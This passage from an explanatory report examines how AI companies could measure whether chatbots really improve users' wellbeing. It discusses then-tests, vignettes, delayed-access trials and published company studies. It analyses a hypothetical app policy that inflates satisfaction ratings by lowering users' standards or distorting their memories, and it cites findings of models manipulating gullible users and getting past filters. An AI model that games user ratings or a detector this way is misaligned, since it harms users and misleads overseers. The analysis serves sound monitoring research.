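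Interviews may work better. Sprangers and colleagues recommend showing people their earlier answers and asking open questions about any difference. A user of policy B might explain that he has learned to be grateful because others have so much less. Even if he is repeating what the app told him and approves of the change, his explanation shows whom he now compares himself with.

### Why a detector should not become a training target

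Having seen these problems, the company might decide to reward the adjusted change instead of the plain report. Let h₀ and h₁ be users' wellbeing before and after, k their present standard, and e the amount by which they remember their starting state as worse than it was. With the steps of the scale unchanged, the score is

adjusted change = (h₁ − k) − (h₀ − e − k) = h₁ − h₀ + e.

The standard cancels out, so lowering it no longer raises a policy's score. This is an improvement at first. If only policy B distorts memory, and does so by one point, policy C scores 1.0 while A and B score 0.5 each. The company would choose C, the policy that helps most.

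But each point of false memory now adds a full point to the score. A new version of policy B that led users to remember their starting state as two points worse would score 1.5 and beat policy C. Nothing rewarded this behaviour while the then-test was only a check, but training makes it more frequent once the then-test is the target. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

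Using a detector as a filter is safer but has a similar weakness. Suppose a company has 100 versions of its app, of which 20 raise reports by changing users' standards. The detector flags 16 of those 20 and none of the others, which leaves 84 versions, only four of them (fewer than 5 percent) misleading. But if changing standards raises reports more than honest help does, one of those four will have the highest reports, and the company will release it.

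Repeated attempts weaken the filter further. If each misleading version has a 20 percent chance of passing and developers test ten revisions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

A company benefits from a detector's results only if it acts on them, but acting on them can make the detector less reliable. The company can limit this damage by using the detector for only a few release decisions, fixing the number of attempts in advance, and replacing the vignettes afterwards.

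### A monitoring design

A better design measures people's standards before the system can affect those standards, and includes some evidence that is hard for the system to distort. The table gives a possible schedule, and the period lengths are only examples.

| When | People who get the app at once | People who wait |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Rate their lives and several vignettes; describe in words what the points of the scale mean | The same |
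| Weeks 1 to 8 | Use the app | No app |
| End of week 8 | Rate their lives and the vignettes; re-rate their starting state; rate their present lives by their old descriptions | The same |
| Weeks 9 to 12 | No app | No app |
| End of week 12 | Rate their lives again | Rate their lives again, then get the app |

The written descriptions, which Fabian proposed for life satisfaction surveys, preserve a standard that the app did not help form. The next table shows the expected results for the three policies if people apply their old descriptions correctly.

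| | Report after eight weeks | Then-test | Adjusted change | Present life by the old descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Policy A | 6.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 | 6.5 |
| Policy B, accurate memory | 7.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Policy B, false memory | 7.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 | 5.5 |
| Policy C | 5.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 | 7.0 |

When users misremember their starting state, policy B gets the same adjusted change as policy A, which does some good. The old descriptions distinguish the two policies because they don't require anyone to remember that state. If the then-test and the descriptions show change in opposite directions, the company should investigate before relying on either.

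The descriptions have weaknesses too. An app can change how a user reads what he wrote in week 0, even though the text stays the same. If an 8 meant "a job I enjoy", policy B may have led him to believe that he does enjoy his job. Writing the descriptions also takes effort just when people want to try the app, and some will give up. The larger problem is that this step requires people who haven't used such a system, and Zhao and colleagues point out that there are fewer and fewer of them. A company can record only the present standards of existing users, which months of use may already have changed.

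Delayed access shows what the app causes, but the people waiting may use another one. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services, and checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Even so, 19 percent of those in the two-week group who finished the study had broken the rules. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded people who found it harder to do without and who may be affected differently.

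Dropout is another drawback. In that trial, 14 percent of the two-week group and 26 percent of the one-day group did not finish, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. Kirk and colleagues kept 89 percent of the participants in their month-long trial. Unequal dropout can make two randomly chosen groups differ, and Sprangers and colleagues warn that missing answers may themselves be related to response shift. For example, people whose standards have risen may be the first to tire of an app and its surveys.

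The then-test and the vignettes should stay out of training and preferably be managed by people who don't develop the system. The company also has to exclude conversations in which users ask the chatbot about the survey, though it loses some useful data by doing so. Since answering a then-test can affect people's other ratings, researchers might give it to only half of each group, but then each group must be twice as large to detect the same shift.

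Outcomes other than self-reports provide evidence that a change in users' standards cannot directly alter. For the wellbeing app, these might include job changes, sick days, or sleep measured by a wristband. Policy B would leave more people in jobs they had wanted to leave. Such outcomes are hard to interpret on their own, since a user may have good reasons to stay in a job, and collecting them intrudes on people's privacy. But they can reveal errors in reports. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. ChatGPT usage records, which about three quarters of the respondents shared, showed a difference of only 0.11, which could easily be due to chance.

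Researchers can also test the system instead of its users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations against 809 criteria for behaviour that supports or harms people. Another language model scored the conversations, and a majority of experts agreed with it in 83 percent of the cases they reviewed. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7 percent of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1 percent. A test like this could detect an app that answers every complaint by describing someone worse off, even if the app has changed the standards by which its users judge their wellbeing. It cannot show how months of such answers affect real people, and developers can train on a public benchmark as easily as on user ratings.

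The last part of the design is a four-week period without the app. Suppose policy B's users return to their old standard during this period but are still in their bad jobs. Their reports would fall from 7.0 to 5.5, below the waiting group's 6.0. Policy A's users would lose its help and fall from 6.5 to about 6.0. A fall is therefore a warning sign only if it goes below the waiting group's level. Even then it isn't conclusive, because people may be temporarily unhappy about losing an app they liked. The test would also miss a permanent change in standard, because policy B's users would go on reporting 7.0.

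Some effects take time to appear. Zhao and colleagues found that the two-week group was still less lonely two weeks after going back to AI, by 0.16 standard deviations. Its members also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 each, though neither difference had been significant at the end of the two weeks. Only about 70 percent of the original participants answered this final survey. A follow-up requires taking the system away from people who may depend on it for support, so researchers need to have another source of help ready.

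### How many people it takes

To compare the averages of two groups of equal size, researchers need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each. Here d is the difference they want to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 from a power of 80 percent, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For d = 0.2, which is at the low end of the typical recalibration in patients, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or about 390. If a fifth of the participants drop out, researchers have to recruit about 490 for each group.

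At $40 for each week without AI, paying 390 people to wait for 12 weeks and another 390 to stop for 4 would cost about $250,000, excluding any payment for answering surveys. A large AI company can easily afford this, but few university departments can.

The required number rises quickly for smaller effects. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people in each group. Zhao and colleagues detected an effect of that size on loneliness with just over 300 in each, because they surveyed people up to five times and compared each person with their own starting point. In the design above, adjusting only for the first rating would reduce the number by 36 percent, from 390 to about 250, if first and later ratings correlate at 0.6.

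These numbers are for average effects. In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to manipulate only the 2 percent of simulated users who were gullible. At that rate, a group of 390 real users would include about eight gullible people. Even if the system shifted the standards of all eight by one standard deviation, the group average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting that would take over 39,000 people in each group. To find such cases, a company would have to read conversations and look for the users whose answers changed most.

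### What AI companies measured in 2025 and 2026

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits don't depend on how anyone uses a rating scale, but people may also come back because human company now satisfies them less. *OpenAI refines ChatGPT to prioritize user progress not engagement* reports that the company was also changing how it used feedback, to judge long-term usefulness instead of short-term satisfaction.

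OpenAI began studying users' wellbeing with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in early 2025. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Studies Emotional Effect of AI Usage Amid Reports of Suicides* (2025) quotes OpenAI's reason for combining usage data, which show how people behave of their own accord, with controlled studies, which can isolate causes. Participants rated their own loneliness, emotional dependence, and other reported outcomes, so neither kind of evidence could show whether the standards they used to rate themselves had changed.

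In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI said that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. The update describes parental controls, a planned feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, and work with a Council on Well-Being and AI and a network of physicians. These safeguards are meant to protect people, especially those in difficulty, but they don't measure how ordinary users' lives are changing, or the standards by which users judge them.

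In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic argued that it needed to know more about how AI models affect people's emotions and wellbeing, since more people were turning to them as coaches, counsellors and partners. That December, it used an AI interviewer to ask tens of thousands of Claude users, in 70 languages, about their hopes and fears, and published the results as *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

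Anthropic published its most direct study of wellbeing in December 2026. The company surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to records of their use, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026). Participants rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Anthropic concluded in *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) that how people approached AI was more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude.

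The drop in capability ratings may be a case of response shift. According to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the average capability rating fell from 4.21 to 4.12, the only significant change among the four measures. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27. Yet 80 percent of those interviewed about their skills said they had improved a skill or learned a new one.

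People may have become less capable, and a quarter of the youngest group did report losing skills, compared with 7 percent of those aged 45 and over. Or they may be as capable as before but judge themselves more strictly because they now compare their work with Claude's. Howard's students on the helping skills course also improved without rating themselves higher. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a test of skills without AI in both months and a then-test in September. Everyone in the study used Claude, so there was no comparison group, and something else that year, such as a harder job market for young people, could have caused the fall.

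Huxiu also reports that Anthropic used Claude to score how positive people's attitudes to AI were in the interviews. This makes large studies affordable, but it also makes the product under study part of the measuring instrument. If a company compares interviews scored by two versions of its model, a change in the model's scoring can look like a change in the users. Having people, or another developer's model, score a sample of the same interviews would be a useful check.

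Outside researchers could check the scoring and also hold the then-tests and vignettes that a company's training teams should not see. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which three outside groups studied how people use Claude: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic chose them for their expertise and because it already knew and trusted them, so they were not fully independent, but groups like these could still fill this role.

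### Advice to health-care decision makers

Health-care organizations have had longer to consider what to do with ratings whose meaning may have changed. Sawatzky and colleagues give separate advice to clinicians, managers and policymakers. They acknowledge that few studies have examined how often response shift leads to bad decisions, so their advice rests mostly on reasoning and single examples.

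Sawatzky and colleagues advise clinicians to discuss a patient's scores with the patient before acting on them. If psychotherapy has made a depressed patient better at noticing her symptoms, as Fokkema and colleagues concluded it can, a clinician who sees only a worse score might stop a treatment that works. If a conversation isn't possible, the clinician can consider what else might have changed the patient's answers, such as a course on coping after chemotherapy. Sawatzky and colleagues warn that using questionnaires routinely without such care may do more harm than good. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't have someone talk to each of them, and if the chatbot held the conversation, it could influence the user's explanation as well as the score.

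Managers who use average scores to compare clinics or decide whether to continue a programme are advised to follow the same individuals over time, look for response shift, and adjust for it before calculating averages. In a study of a self-management programme for people with arthritis, about 87 percent of participants had changed their standard on at least one question. Some had realized that their health before the programme was worse than they had thought. Unadjusted scores would then understate the benefit, and managers might cancel a useful programme. The 87 percent probably overstates the problem, because it includes people who changed their standard on only one question, but the advice doesn't depend on that figure. A satisfaction survey that reaches different users every month cannot detect such changes, because nobody answers it twice.

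Whether policymakers should adjust for response shift depends on what they mean by health. If health is the absence of disease, they need to adjust, because a patient who has come to terms with an illness still has it. If health includes the ability to adapt and manage one's own life, they may not need to, since adapting is then part of being healthy.

When deciding which treatments to pay for, many countries have patients describe their health in fairly factual terms, such as whether they can walk or wash themselves, and have members of the public judge how good or bad that state is. This compromise reduces the effect of patients' changed standards on the result. The public mostly judges these conditions to be worse than patients do, except for depression. Developers of an AI product could similarly have users report facts about their work, sleep and friendships, and have people who don't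 use the product judge how good such a life is. The product would not have changed those people's standards, but they could misjudge lives they have never lived, much as healthy people misjudged life on dialysis.
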